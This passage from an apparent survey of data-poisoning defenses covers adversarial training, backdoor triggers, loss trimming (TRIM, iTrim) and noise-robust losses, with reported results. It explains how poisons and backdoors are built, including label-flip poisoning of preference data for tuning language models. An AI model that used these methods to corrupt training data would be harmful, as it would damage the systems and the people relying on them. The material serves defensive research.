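The proof starts with a clean input $x$ and its poisoned version $\hat{x}$. If $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, then $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat{x}$, so the worst loss within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat{x}$ is at least as high as the loss at $x$. Averaging over all inputs gives the inequality. Tao and colleagues state the inequality in terms of the Wasserstein distance between data distributions. A defender who lowers the right-hand side by training on the poisoned data lowers an upper bound on the error on clean data, without knowing which images the attacker changed or how.

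The ceiling may be far too high to be useful. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained a network adversarially on clean CIFAR-10 images. It classified 82% of ordinary test images correctly, but only about 51% of perturbed ones. If the loss is the share of mistakes, the theorem guarantees this model an accuracy of only about 51%, even without poisoning. The theorem also concerns whole distributions, while a real defender has a finite training set and can't be sure that what the model learns will generalize.

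The guarantee also requires the defender's budget to be at least as large as the attacker's. If it is smaller, the clean image may lie outside the region the defender searches. If it is much larger, the ceiling rises and the model may lose accuracy without gaining protection. In practice, the defender's budget need not match the attacker's exactly. In one set of tests by Tao and colleagues, the attacker's budget was 0.5, measured as the overall size of the change to an image. The best budget for the defender ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the attack.

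Finally, a low average loss does not rule out a mistake on the one image a targeted attacker has chosen. In one CIFAR-10 setting in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, the attacker perturbs 4% of the training images by up to 16 out of 255, while the victim trains adversarially with a budget of only 2 out of 255. The theorem offers no protection there, because the perturbations exceed the training budget and the theorem limits only the average loss.

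### Tests against availability poisoning

The attacks in these tests, which Tao and colleagues call delusive attacks, perturb every training image by at most 8 out of 255 and leave the labels correct. Several use a clean model to add evidence for a different class to each image, while others strengthen the evidence for the correct class. A simpler version adds the same perturbation to all images of a class, and the crudest adds one random pattern per class, which takes a few seconds to make.

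Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, studied error-maximizing poisons, which raise a clean model's loss as far as the perturbation budget allows. A ResNet-18 trained on them classified 6.25% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, less than the 10% expected from guessing. It classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, but only 6.16% of their clean originals.

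A perturbed dog picture may contain features that a network associates with cats. Because the label is still "dog", a network trained on such pictures learns that cat features indicate dogs, and then misclassifies real cats. To check this, Fowl and colleagues gave the poisoned images the labels that the attacker's model assigned to them. Accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. A defender can't relabel the images this way, because it requires the attacker's model or clean data to train a similar one.

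Unlearnable examples instead use perturbations that lower the loss, so the network can fit the training set using the added noise and learns little from the rest of the image. People have proposed using them to stop companies from training on personal photographs, in which case the "attacker" is protecting private data.

The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. In the adversarial training column, the defender's budget is also 8 out of 255.

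| Training data | Tested by | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Tao and colleagues, 2021 | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| Perturbed toward another class | same paper | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| Perturbed toward the correct class | same paper | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| One random pattern per class | same paper | 10.1% | 84.6% |
| Clean | Tao and colleagues, 2022 | 94.2% | 82.2% |
| Unlearnable examples | same paper | 22.7% | 83.7% |
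| Error-maximizing poisons | same paper | 8.6% | 77.4% |
| Error-maximizing poisons, aimed at a chosen wrong class | Fowl and colleagues | 7.3% | 83.0% |

Apart from one error-maximizing attack, the poisons made little difference once the defender trained adversarially. Some poisoned sets gave slightly better results than clean data, so most of the remaining loss of accuracy comes from adversarial training itself. Simpler defenses did not work against these attacks. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, clipping gradients and adding noise to them gave 24.6% accuracy, blending pairs of images gave 15.9%, and random noise gave 6.6%. Random noise had stopped gradient matching attacks in other experiments. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the attacker here altered the whole training set to support the same false associations, so noise leaves much of that signal intact.

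Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how much of the data the attacker controls. Fowl and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on a mix of clean and poisoned images. It reached 85.3% accuracy with 10% clean images, slightly more than adversarial training had achieved on fully poisoned data, and 92.2% with 50% clean images. A developer with even a modest amount of trustworthy data may therefore do better with ordinary training, at least against this attack. Adversarial training reduces accuracy even more on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 network whose accuracy on clean data fell from 76.1% to 47.9% when it was trained this way.

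### Why the defense works, and why it costs accuracy

Ordinary training uses both robust and non-robust features. Robust features still indicate the right class after any perturbation within the budget. Non-robust features are also useful, but a small perturbation can reverse what they indicate. For example, a dog's overall shape might be robust and a faint texture non-robust.

Tao and colleagues analyzed a simple model of this. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature averages $y$, and $d$ weak features each average $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. Every feature has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\eta=0.01$, $\sigma=1$ and $d=30{,}000$, their formulas imply that the best classifier for clean data uses all the features and is right 97.7% of the time.

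If the attacker shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$, so that its average becomes $-\eta y$, the best classifier for the poisoned data treats each weak feature as evidence for the wrong label. Its accuracy on clean data is 15.9%. If the defender trains adversarially with a budget of $2\eta$, the worst-case perturbation can reverse any weak feature, so the best linear classifier gives them all zero weight. It uses only the strong feature and reaches 84.1% accuracy on clean data. Accuracy does not return to 97.7% because the weak features it ignores were useful before the attacker corrupted them.

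### Poisons made for adversarially trained models

To attack this defense, an attacker should adversarially train the model used to compute the perturbations. Earlier attackers usually used an ordinarily trained model, but *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) points out that the resulting perturbations consist of non-robust features, which adversarial training discards. The attacker's model has to rely on robust features to affect an adversarially trained victim.

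Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, used this idea to make what they call entangled features. The attacker trains a moderately robust model and computes the average feature vector for each class. The attacker then perturbs every training image to move its features away from its own class's average or toward another class's. This makes the robust features of different classes overlap. Adversarial training relies on robust features, so it can't discard them as it does non-robust ones.

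With the attacker and defender each limited to perturbations of 8/255, the attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.31 percentage points. Wen and colleagues report that this is seven times the effect of earlier attacks and equivalent to discarding 83% of the training data. Tao and colleagues found a similar loss from discarding data in their 2022 paper, where an adversarially trained network reached 82.2% accuracy when trained on the full clean training set and 71.0% when trained on a fifth of it.

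The attack is consistent with the theorem. A poisoned image may already lie 8 units from the original, in the direction of another class. The defender then requires the model to give the original label to every image within 8 units of the poisoned one, including images up to 16 units from the original. These regions can overlap for neighboring classes, so that the same image would need two different labels. No model can then achieve a low adversarial risk on the poisoned data, which makes the right-hand side of the inequality large.

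Even so, error-maximizing poisons reduce an adversarially trained model's accuracy far less than an ordinary model's. Attackers do the most damage to ordinary models by perturbing non-robust features, and to adversarially trained ones by perturbing robust features. Wen and colleagues show that a hybrid attack can harm both, which helps an attacker who doesn't know how the victim will train. They also report that their feature-entangling attack still works against larger defense budgets, with partly poisoned data sets and on unfamiliar architectures.

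How the attacker moves the features also matters. Fowl and colleagues computed error-maximizing poisons on an adversarially trained model, but the attack was ineffective. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the choice of perturbation. In their 2022 paper, they instead used a slightly robust model, trained with a perturbation budget of 2/255, and strengthened the evidence for each image's correct class. The victim's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.1% on ordinary test images but fell from 50.6% to 37.6% on test images perturbed by projected gradient descent.

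They call this a stability attack because it removes the protection against test-time attacks that adversarial training should provide. In the simple model with strong and weak features, the attacker raises the average of each weak feature from $\eta$ to $\eta+\varepsilon$. The defender's worst-case perturbation subtracts $\varepsilon$ and leaves $\eta$, so the classifier relies on weak features as much as one trained normally on clean data. Someone who checked only clean accuracy would think the poisoned model was better.

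Adversarial training with a larger budget counters the attack. Any test input within $\varepsilon$ of a clean image is within $2\varepsilon$ of the poisoned version, so a budget of $2\varepsilon$ includes it. In practice, a budget of 14/255 was enough on CIFAR-10. It restored accuracy on perturbed images to 52.9%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 80.0%, about two points lower than after standard adversarial training on clean data.

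### Backdoors and the shape of the perturbation

The theorem assumes a small change to every pixel. A backdoor trigger may replace a few pixels completely, which puts the clean image far outside the region the defender searches.

An experiment in the 2021 paper by Tao and colleagues shows how much the shape of that region matters. Each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and the digit alone was enough to identify the class. After ordinary training, a network ignored the vehicle and did no better than chance when the researchers randomized the digits. Adversarial training with small changes across the whole image did not help, leaving accuracy with randomized digits at 51.6%. That accuracy rose to 91.2% when the defender could change the digit half almost at will but had to leave the vehicle alone, a defense that required knowing where the misleading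 feature was.

Adversarial training can help the attacker. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, added a small sticker to 5% of the training images, all of them from the class the attacker wanted the model to predict, so the labels stayed correct. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 99.9% with a 3-by-3-pixel sticker and from 31.1% to 69.8% with a single-pixel trigger. On ImageNet, the rate rose from 3.9% to 65.4% with a 21-by-21-pixel sticker.

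Weng and colleagues explain this by the model's greater dependence on robust features. A sticker that always appears with the same label and survives small perturbations is a robust feature, so the model tends to learn it. They call this a trade-off between resistance to test-time attacks and resistance to backdoors. In its meta-review of the paper, NeurIPS (2020) favored the narrower claim that robust models use different features and so more readily learn triggers consistent with the image's class. Later results support the narrower claim, because adversarial training weakens other triggers.

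In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both the trigger and the perturbation used in training. Against a small checkerboard patch on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training made the attack more successful as the perturbation budget grew, up to 100% at 12/255. At 16/255, the success rate fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. They also tried spatial adversarial training, which shifts the positions of pixels slightly instead of changing their colors. This distorts the patch, and it lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 3%, with 84.2% clean accuracy.

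The results were reversed for a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image. Spatial training left the attack's success rate at about 80%, while standard adversarial training with a budget of only 4 lowered it from 98.5% to 4.6%. The search for the worst perturbation was important here, since random noise that reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount still let the attack succeed 57% of the time.

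Since a defender doesn't know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate of seven attacks fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and no attack succeeded more than 6% of the time. Clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%, and one attack still succeeded 22.9% of the time.

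Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defense and used gradient matching to craft poisons against an adversarially trained surrogate. This attack succeeded at most 2.8% of the time against standard adversarial training with a budget of 8, compared with up to 48.7% against ordinary training. They suspect that the optimization problem was too hard to solve. The test is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker who knew about the defense could instead use an ordinary visible patch, which does much better against it.

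### Removing the examples that resist perturbation

*Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) presents a three-step method that uses the strength of patch triggers to find them.

1. The defender trains a model in the ordinary way on all the data for 20 epochs. If there is a backdoor, the model learns it.
2. The defender attacks every training image with a perturbation of at most 2 out of 255. Most clean images flip to another class, because an ordinarily trained model is easy to fool. An image with a strong patch trigger usually keeps its prediction, since the model has learned to treat the patch as decisive. The defender removes the images that resist, choosing the cutoff automatically from the distribution of losses after the attack.
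3. The defender trains a new model adversarially on the remaining images, with a budget of 8. This suppresses the weaker triggers that survived the filter.

The table shows why both the filter and the adversarial training are necessary. In these CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training set, or 5% for the clean-label patch. The last three columns give attack success rates.

| Trigger | Poison rate after filtering | Adversarial training, no filter | Filter, then ordinary training | Full method |
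|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 0.13% | 100% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Clean-label patch | 0% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Stripes that vary by image | 0.32% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 6.9% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 10.0% | 3.4% | 99.95% | 2.6% |
| Slight warping of the whole image (WaNet) | 11.5% | 3.6% | 98.6% | 3.3% |

The filter doesn't have to catch every poisoned image if the model is trained adversarially. With the varying stripes, the few poisoned images left were enough to plant the backdoor in an ordinarily trained model but mostly failed against an adversarially trained one. Zhao and Wressnegger found that adversarial training can suppress even patch triggers when few poisoned images remain.

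Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 3.0% and clean accuracy was 82.9%, about the same as with adversarial training alone. Four competing defenses kept average clean accuracy between 88% and 91%, but each let at least one attack succeed more than half the time. The filter also discards clean data. It removed about half of the images from an unpoisoned set of traffic signs, though accuracy after adversarial training fell only from 89.3% to 87.4%.

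With 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the warping attack succeeded 14.3% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 72.2%. That attack also adds decoy images with random warping, so the attacker had altered 60% of the training set in total. All seven attacks were existing ones, not designed against this defense. An attacker who knew about the defense would look for a trigger weak enough for a perturbation of 2 to flip the prediction, but strong enough to survive adversarial training with a budget of 8.

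## When does discarding high-loss examples recover the clean model?

Zhao and Wressnegger's filter discards training images that resist perturbation. An older, simpler rule discards the examples that the model fits worst. This rule can recover almost exactly the model trained on clean data, provided the poisons contradict the clean examples strongly enough to stand out, but it can also fail on a data set of five points.

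### The trimmed loss

To minimize the trimmed loss, the defender chooses the parameters together with $S$, the fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples to keep:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor}\;\sum_{i\in S}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The idea of discarding high-loss examples comes from statistics. A residual is the gap between a point's actual and predicted output, and ordinary least squares finds the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Because the residuals are squared, a single extreme point can move the line arbitrarily far. In 1984 Peter Rousseeuw proposed least trimmed squares, which minimizes the sum over only the $k$ best-fitted of $n$ points.

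Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It is practically zero for ordinary least squares, since one bad point is enough, and approaches one half for least trimmed squares on large data sets. No method can do much better, because once the bad points outnumber the good ones, the data can't show which group is good. With $n$ points and $p$ coefficients, least trimmed squares withstands $\lfloor (n-p)/2\rfloor$ bad points, according to *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022). To get this much protection, the defender has to discard almost half of the data. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) notes that this makes the estimate less precise, since many of the discarded points may be good. Even when the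 share of bad data is below the breakdown point, the error is only guaranteed to be finite and can still be large.

### Fitting, dropping and refitting

The obvious way to find the exact solution is to fit a separate model to every possible subset, as *BSA* (2010) describes. For dropping 20 points out of 100, that means more than $10^{20}$ fits. In practice, defenders alternate between the two choices:

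1. Fit the model to all the examples, or to a random subset.
2. Compute the loss of every example and keep the fraction $\alpha$ with the lowest losses.
3. Refit the model to the examples just kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, choosing from all the examples each time, until the kept set stops changing.

Step 2 selects the examples with the lowest loss under the current model, and step 3 fits the model with the lowest loss on those examples, so neither step can raise the trimmed loss. The procedure must stop because there are finitely many subsets, but it may stop at a local minimum, a solution that neither step can improve even though a better one exists.

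Suppose the clean data are the points (1,2), (2,4), (3,6) and (4,8), which lie on a line through the origin with slope 2. The least-squares slope for a line through the origin is $\sum x_iy_i/\sum x_i^2$. An attacker adds one point, and the defender keeps four of the five. The table shows each point's absolute residual when the poison is (4,0) and when it is (10,5).

| Point | Poison (4,0), first fit: slope 1.30 | Poison (10,5), first fit: slope 0.85 | Poison (10,5), second fit: slope 0.68 |
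|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 0.70 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| (2,4) | 1.39 | 2.31 | 2.63 |
| (3,6) | 2.09 | 3.46 | 3.95 |
| (4,8) | 2.78 | 4.62 | 5.26 |
| Poison | 5.22 | 3.46 | 1.84 |

When the poison is (4,0), it has the largest residual, so the defender drops it, and refitting gives a slope of exactly 2. When the poison is (10,5), the clean point (4,8) has the largest residual. Dropping that point lowers the slope to 0.68, which fits the poison better and (4,8) even worse, so the next round keeps the same four points and the procedure stops. The exact trimmed solution is still a slope of 2, because that line goes through four of the five points and has a trimmed loss of zero, compared with 27.6 at a slope of 0.68.

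The poison (10,5) does so much damage because its input is large. A point's weight in the slope formula is the square of its input, so the poison has a weight of 100, while the four clean points have a combined weight of 30. The poison therefore pulls the line toward itself, which shrinks its own residual. Statisticians call this a high-leverage point.

A better starting point can avoid the trap. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes FAST-LTS, an algorithm that draws very small random sets of points, starts from the line or plane through each set, and keeps the best result. A small set is much more likely than a large one to contain no bad points. In the example, one point determines a line through the origin, and starting from any of the four clean points leads to a slope of 2. Good starts are not always enough on harder problems. In simulations with 30% bad data,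 *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* found large errors from ltsReg, a software routine for least trimmed squares, although the exact method should withstand that much bad data.

### TRIM and poisoned regression

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues turned this procedure into a poisoning defense called TRIM in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). TRIM starts from a random subset as large as the clean data set, so the defender has to know how many points the attacker added. Starting with such a large subset is a weakness because, with the poison (10,5), only one of the five possible subsets of four points leads to the right slope.

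Jagielski and colleagues used linear regression to predict doses of the blood thinner Warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices, with 1,400 records from each data set. They scaled all inputs and outputs to between 0 and 1. The attacker controlled up to 20% of the training set and wanted to raise the error on ordinary inputs. The poisoned examples had to stay within the same 0 to 1 range, which limits their leverage.

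The poisons came from two attacks. The optimization attack copies training points, usually moves their outputs to the opposite end of the range, and then adjusts the points by following the gradient of the victim model's error. The statistical attack draws points with the same mean and covariance as the training data, rounds each input to 0 or 1, and sets the output to whichever end of the range gives the larger loss. It took at most about a tenth of a second, while optimization took minutes, but it was usually a little weaker. At a 20% poison rate, the optimization attack changed the median patient's predicted Warfarin dose by 139% in one type of regression.

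Against the optimization attack, TRIM kept the mean squared error within 1% of the clean model's, or below it, in every test, and took about 0.02 seconds. Older methods were much less reliable. On house prices, the attack raised the error of one type of regression 60-fold. Huber regression, whose loss grows more slowly for large residuals, more than tripled that error. RANSAC, which fits random subsets and looks for one that leaves few outliers, ended with 4.7 times the clean model's error. Jagielski and colleagues attribute these failures to the poisons' resemblance to ordinary data. But the poisons' outputs were mostly at the wrong end of the range, so a roughly correct model would have large residuals on them, which TRIM needs to identify them.

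TRIM also comes with a guarantee. Let $\rho$ be the number of poisons divided by the number $n$ of clean points, $\theta^*$ the model trained on clean data, and $\hat\theta$ the exact solution of the trimmed problem when the defender keeps $n$ points. For ordinary least squares, there is a set $D'$ of $(1-\rho)n$ clean points on which

$$\text{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\rho}\;\text{MSE}(D_{\text{clean}},\theta^*)$$

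The defender could keep exactly the $n$ clean points, so the best choice of $n$ points has a total loss no higher than that of $\theta^*$ on the clean data. At most $\rho n$ of the chosen points are poisons. The other $(1-\rho)n$ or more are clean, and their loss can't exceed the total. Their average loss is therefore at most $1/(1-\rho)$ times the average loss of $\theta^*$ on the clean data. This factor is 1.25 if the attacker adds 20 poisons for every 100 clean points. The bound holds however the attacker made the poisons.

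The guarantee applies only to the exact solution, which the alternating procedure may not find. In the five-point example, the clean error is zero, so the exact solution must fit three clean points perfectly. The procedure instead returns 0.68, which has a mean squared error of about 8 on the three clean points it keeps. The inequality also does not cover up to $\rho n$ clean points, on which the model may be arbitrarily wrong. An attacker who wants mistakes only on a small group of inputs could therefore succeed even when the inequality holds.

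Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, tried to make the search for a clean start more reliable. Their defense, Proda, fits a model to each of many small random groups of points, finds the points closest to each model, refits, and keeps the result with the lowest error. If a share $r$ of the data is poisoned and each group has $\gamma$ points, the chance that all $\beta$ groups contain a poison is

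$$\big(1-(1-r)^\gamma\big)^\beta$$

A model with five inputs can be fitted to groups of six points. If 20% of the data is poisoned, drawing 38 such groups at random brings the chance that every group contains poison below 1 in 100,000. Groups of 50 would require about 800,000 draws to achieve the same. The full house-price data have 275 inputs, so each group needs at least 276 points, and the chance that such a group is clean is about 2 in $10^{27}$. Wen and colleagues tested the defense with only three to eight inputs per data set. Searching for clean groups is therefore practical only for models with few inputs.

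### Trimming neural networks

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, applied the same alternation to any model whose per-example loss the defender can compute. They also proved how fast it converges in linear regression. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters and $\theta_t$ the estimate after $t$ rounds. With high probability,

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\rVert\;\le\;\kappa_t\,\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert+c_1\sqrt{\kappa_t}\,\sigma+\frac{c_2\,\xi_t}{n}\,\sigma,\qquad \kappa_t\le\tfrac12$$

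Here $\sigma$ is the noise in the outputs, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\xi_t$ grows more slowly than the number of examples $n$. Each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from the noise terms. The last term vanishes as the data set grows, but the middle term does not, so the estimate can stay slightly wrong no matter how much data the defender has.

The theorem allows the attacker to replace outputs with any values, but not to change inputs. The defender must keep a smaller fraction of the examples than the fraction that is truly clean, and the clean fraction must be above a certain threshold. Every large subset of the inputs must also determine the model about equally well, which rules out a point that outweighs all the others, as (10,5) does. These conditions fit wrong labels much better than deliberate poisons. Attackers who plant a trigger or make a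 clean-label poison change the input, so the theorem does not cover them.

It also doesn't cover deep networks, where trimming has an additional problem. A straight line can't go through both the clean points and a contradictory poison, so some points must have large residuals. A big network can eventually fit all of them, so none has a large loss. Shen and Sanghavi observed that, early in training, networks were more accurate on clean examples than on the mislabeled and backdoored ones they tried. They therefore cut training short in the first few rounds, dropped the highest-loss examples, and restarted from random parameters. Other backdoored examples may not be slow to learn.

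The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. With random errors, each mislabeled image has a randomly chosen wrong label. With systematic errors, all mislabeled images from a given class have the same wrong label, as they might in an attack. The defender dropped five percentage points more of the data than was mislabeled.

| Correctly labeled share | Kind of error | Training on everything | Trimming | Training on the correct labels only |
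|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | systematic | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| 80% | systematic | 80.2% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| 60% | systematic | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| 70% | random | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| 50% | random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 30% | random | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |

Trimming came within about two percentage points of the clean model's accuracy when 10% or 20% of the labels were systematically wrong, but fell nine points short when 40% were. In a separate comparison on data with 60% clean labels, it reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for a method that also used 1,000 images with verified labels.

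For the backdoor test, Shen and Sanghavi added a small X or L shape to images from one class and labeled them as another. These dirty-label poisons amounted to 5% of the target class. The defender dropped 2% of the training set, several times the number of poisons. Across four pairs of classes, the attack success rate fell from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%, and clean accuracy changed by at most about half a percentage point. The defense performed poorly without early stopping.

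Trimming also worked without labels. Shen and Sanghavi trained an image generator on a mixture of 70% handwritten digits and 30% pictures of clothing. In each round, they dropped the images with the highest loss under the discriminator, the part of the system that judges whether an image is real. After five rounds, 97% of the selected images were digits. When they started with 80% digits, the share fell to 77% in the first round but reached 100% by the fifth, so trimming can recover from a bad first selection.

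### How many examples to drop

In these experiments the defender knew, at least roughly, how much of the data was bad. Dropping too few examples leaves poisons in the data, and dropping too many removes useful examples. The clean examples with the highest losses are often unusual or difficult, so removing them can do more harm than removing the same number at random.

Shen and Sanghavi measured how discarding too much data affects accuracy on a small set of handwritten digits. With 90% correct labels and systematic errors, training on everything gave 92.4% accuracy. Dropping five percentage points too much of the data raised this to 92.7%, but dropping 15 points too much lowered it to 90.6%. With only 30% correct labels and random errors, dropping 15 points too much left a training set half the size of the clean data, and accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 80.9% for training on everything.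 A small overestimate of how much to drop can be nearly harmless in an easy problem. In an example in *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026), flipping 1% of the labels lowered a simple classifier's accuracy from 99.1% to 89.3%, and trimming 5% of the data restored it to 98.4%.

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, objected that a real defender does not know the poison rate and can't find it by ordinary validation, because the validation data may be poisoned too. Their defense, iTrim, estimates the rate from the training loss. As the defender drops more examples, the loss on the remaining ones falls steeply until the poisons are gone, then levels off. In the five-point example with the poison (4,0), the mean squared error falls from 8.3 to zero when one point is dropped and stays at zero as more are dropped,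 which indicates that one point was poisoned.

To find the bend, the defender runs TRIM with several assumed poison rates, from zero up to a generous maximum. The defender then picks the first rate at which the training loss is within 0.001 of the loss at the previous rate. As written, this rule picks the rate one step after the bend, so it tends to remove slightly too much data. Müller and colleagues report that thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well on data scaled to between 0 and 1.

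iTrim's developers tested it against their own attack, Flip, which copies real inputs and moves their outputs to the opposite end of the allowed range. They designed Flip because the statistical attack of Jagielski and colleagues hardly affected flexible models. At a 10% poisoning rate, that earlier attack raised a neural network's mean squared error only from 0.051 to 0.055. Its poisons lay in corners of the input space with little real data, so the network could fit them without changing its predictions elsewhere. Flip's poisons have realistic inputs, so they contradict the clean data around them, which makes them more harmful but also easier to detect by their loss.

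On the Warfarin data, Flip poisons amounting to 2% of the data, about the share supplied by an average one of the 59 contributors, raised the median error of seven kinds of model from 8.49 to 11.07. The number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose fell by about 21%. With iTrim, the median error was 8.51. Across 26 data sets, iTrim did consistently better than TRIM when both assumed that at most 14% of the data was poisoned, and the difference was greatest when the true rate was much lower. However, Huber regression without trimming had an error of only 8.46 on the poisoned Warfarin data, although it had failed badly against the optimization attack. How a defense ranks therefore depends on the attack, and Müller and colleagues did not test one that uses low-loss poisons to hide the bend iTrim looks for.

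### Trimming in current training methods

Refitting a large network from scratch several times takes too much computation, so most methods for deep learning select examples during training. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which picks low-loss examples for the other. DivideMix fits a statistical model to the losses and uses it to separate examples that probably have correct labels from the rest. Both are meant for accidental labeling errors.

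Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026), in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied how strictly to filter examples by loss. At each step, their method samples $k$ examples, keeps the share $q$ with the lowest losses, and updates the model on one of those at random. They fitted curves to 200 points, of which between 10% and 40% had badly corrupted outputs. The best value of $q$ was close to the true share of clean points. Always choosing the example with the lowest loss stalled training almost immediately, because an example that the model already fits has almost no gradient and so barely changes the model.

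If every clean example has a lower loss than every corrupted one, and $q$ is below the clean share $p$, the chance of updating on a corrupted example is at most $e^{-2k(p-q)^2}$. With 90% clean data, samples of $k=100$ and $q=0.7$, this bound is about 0.03%. Haddock and colleagues also proved convergence without this separation, even when inputs are corrupted. That result requires samples more than twice as large as the total number of corrupted examples, and it limits how steep the corrupted examples' losses can be, which again restricts leverage. It applies only to convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, so it does not cover neural networks.

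Other methods build the selection into the loss function. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) proposes losses whose gradient becomes zero or changes direction when the model assigns a very low probability to an example's label. The example stays in the data but no longer pulls the model toward its label.

A defender can also trim examples by how much an attack on them would change the gradient, instead of by their loss. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider a method for tuning language models on pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. The attacker swaps the marks on up to $K$ pairs. In the simplified models they analyze, swapping a pair's marks changes its gradient by a fixed amount, which the defender can compute before training and which doesn't depend on which answer is marked as better. The defender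 drops the $K$ pairs for which this amount is largest. An attacker who only swaps marks can't change which pairs are dropped, whereas a swapped pair with a low loss might escape TRIM.

The defender drops the most influential pairs whether or not anyone has tampered with them. This makes the model worse if there was no attack, and a higher estimate of $K$ means losing more pairs. Dropping pairs helped most when the attacker had concentrated on influential ones, but swaps among the remaining pairs still affected training. Yang, Xu and Lai also tested a version that reduces the weight of influential pairs instead of dropping them, which preserves more of the clean data but also more of an attack's effect.

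## Do loss functions designed for wrong labels help against deliberate poisons?

A defender can keep high-loss examples and reduce their influence on training with a noise-robust loss, instead of dropping them. Such losses work well against accidentally wrong labels. They affect a backdoor only until the model has learned the trigger, and they hardly affect poisons with correct labels.

### How cross-entropy treats a wrong label

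A classifier with $k$ classes outputs $k$ probabilities that add up to 1. Let $p$ be the probability for the label that the training set gives, whether or not that label is right. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p)=-\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that the factor $1/p$ gives more weight to examples whose labels disagree with the model's predictions. At the output layer, where the network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities, each example pushes up the score of its given label with strength $1-p$. This strength is 0.1 for a correctly labeled cat image with $p=0.9$, and 0.99, about ten times as much, for a cat image labeled "truck" with $p=0.01$.

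This weighting is useful on clean data because the examples with low $p$ are the ones the model still has to learn. If some labels are wrong, it also makes the model memorize those labels. When Zhang and Sabuncu gave 40% of CIFAR-10 images random wrong labels, the average probability assigned to those labels stayed low at first, then rose quickly as the network began to overfit.

### The symmetry condition

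Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, found a condition under which random wrong labels do not change which classifier is best. They call a loss $L$ symmetric if its values over all possible labels add up to the same constant $C$, whatever the input $x$ and the classifier $f$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}L(f(x),i)=C$$

Suppose each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, and that all $k-1$ wrong labels are equally likely. Let $R(f)$ be the average loss with correct labels and $R^\eta(f)$ the average loss with noisy ones. By the symmetry condition, the losses on the wrong labels add up to $C$ minus the loss on the right one, so

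$$R^\eta(f)=(1-\eta)R(f)+\frac{\eta}{k-1}\big(C-R(f)\big)=\frac{C\eta}{k-1}+\Big(1-\frac{\eta k}{k-1}\Big)R(f)$$

The noise multiplies the clean loss by a fixed number and adds a constant. As long as the multiplier is positive, which requires $\eta<(k-1)/k$, the classifier with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on correct ones. With ten classes, this holds when fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong.

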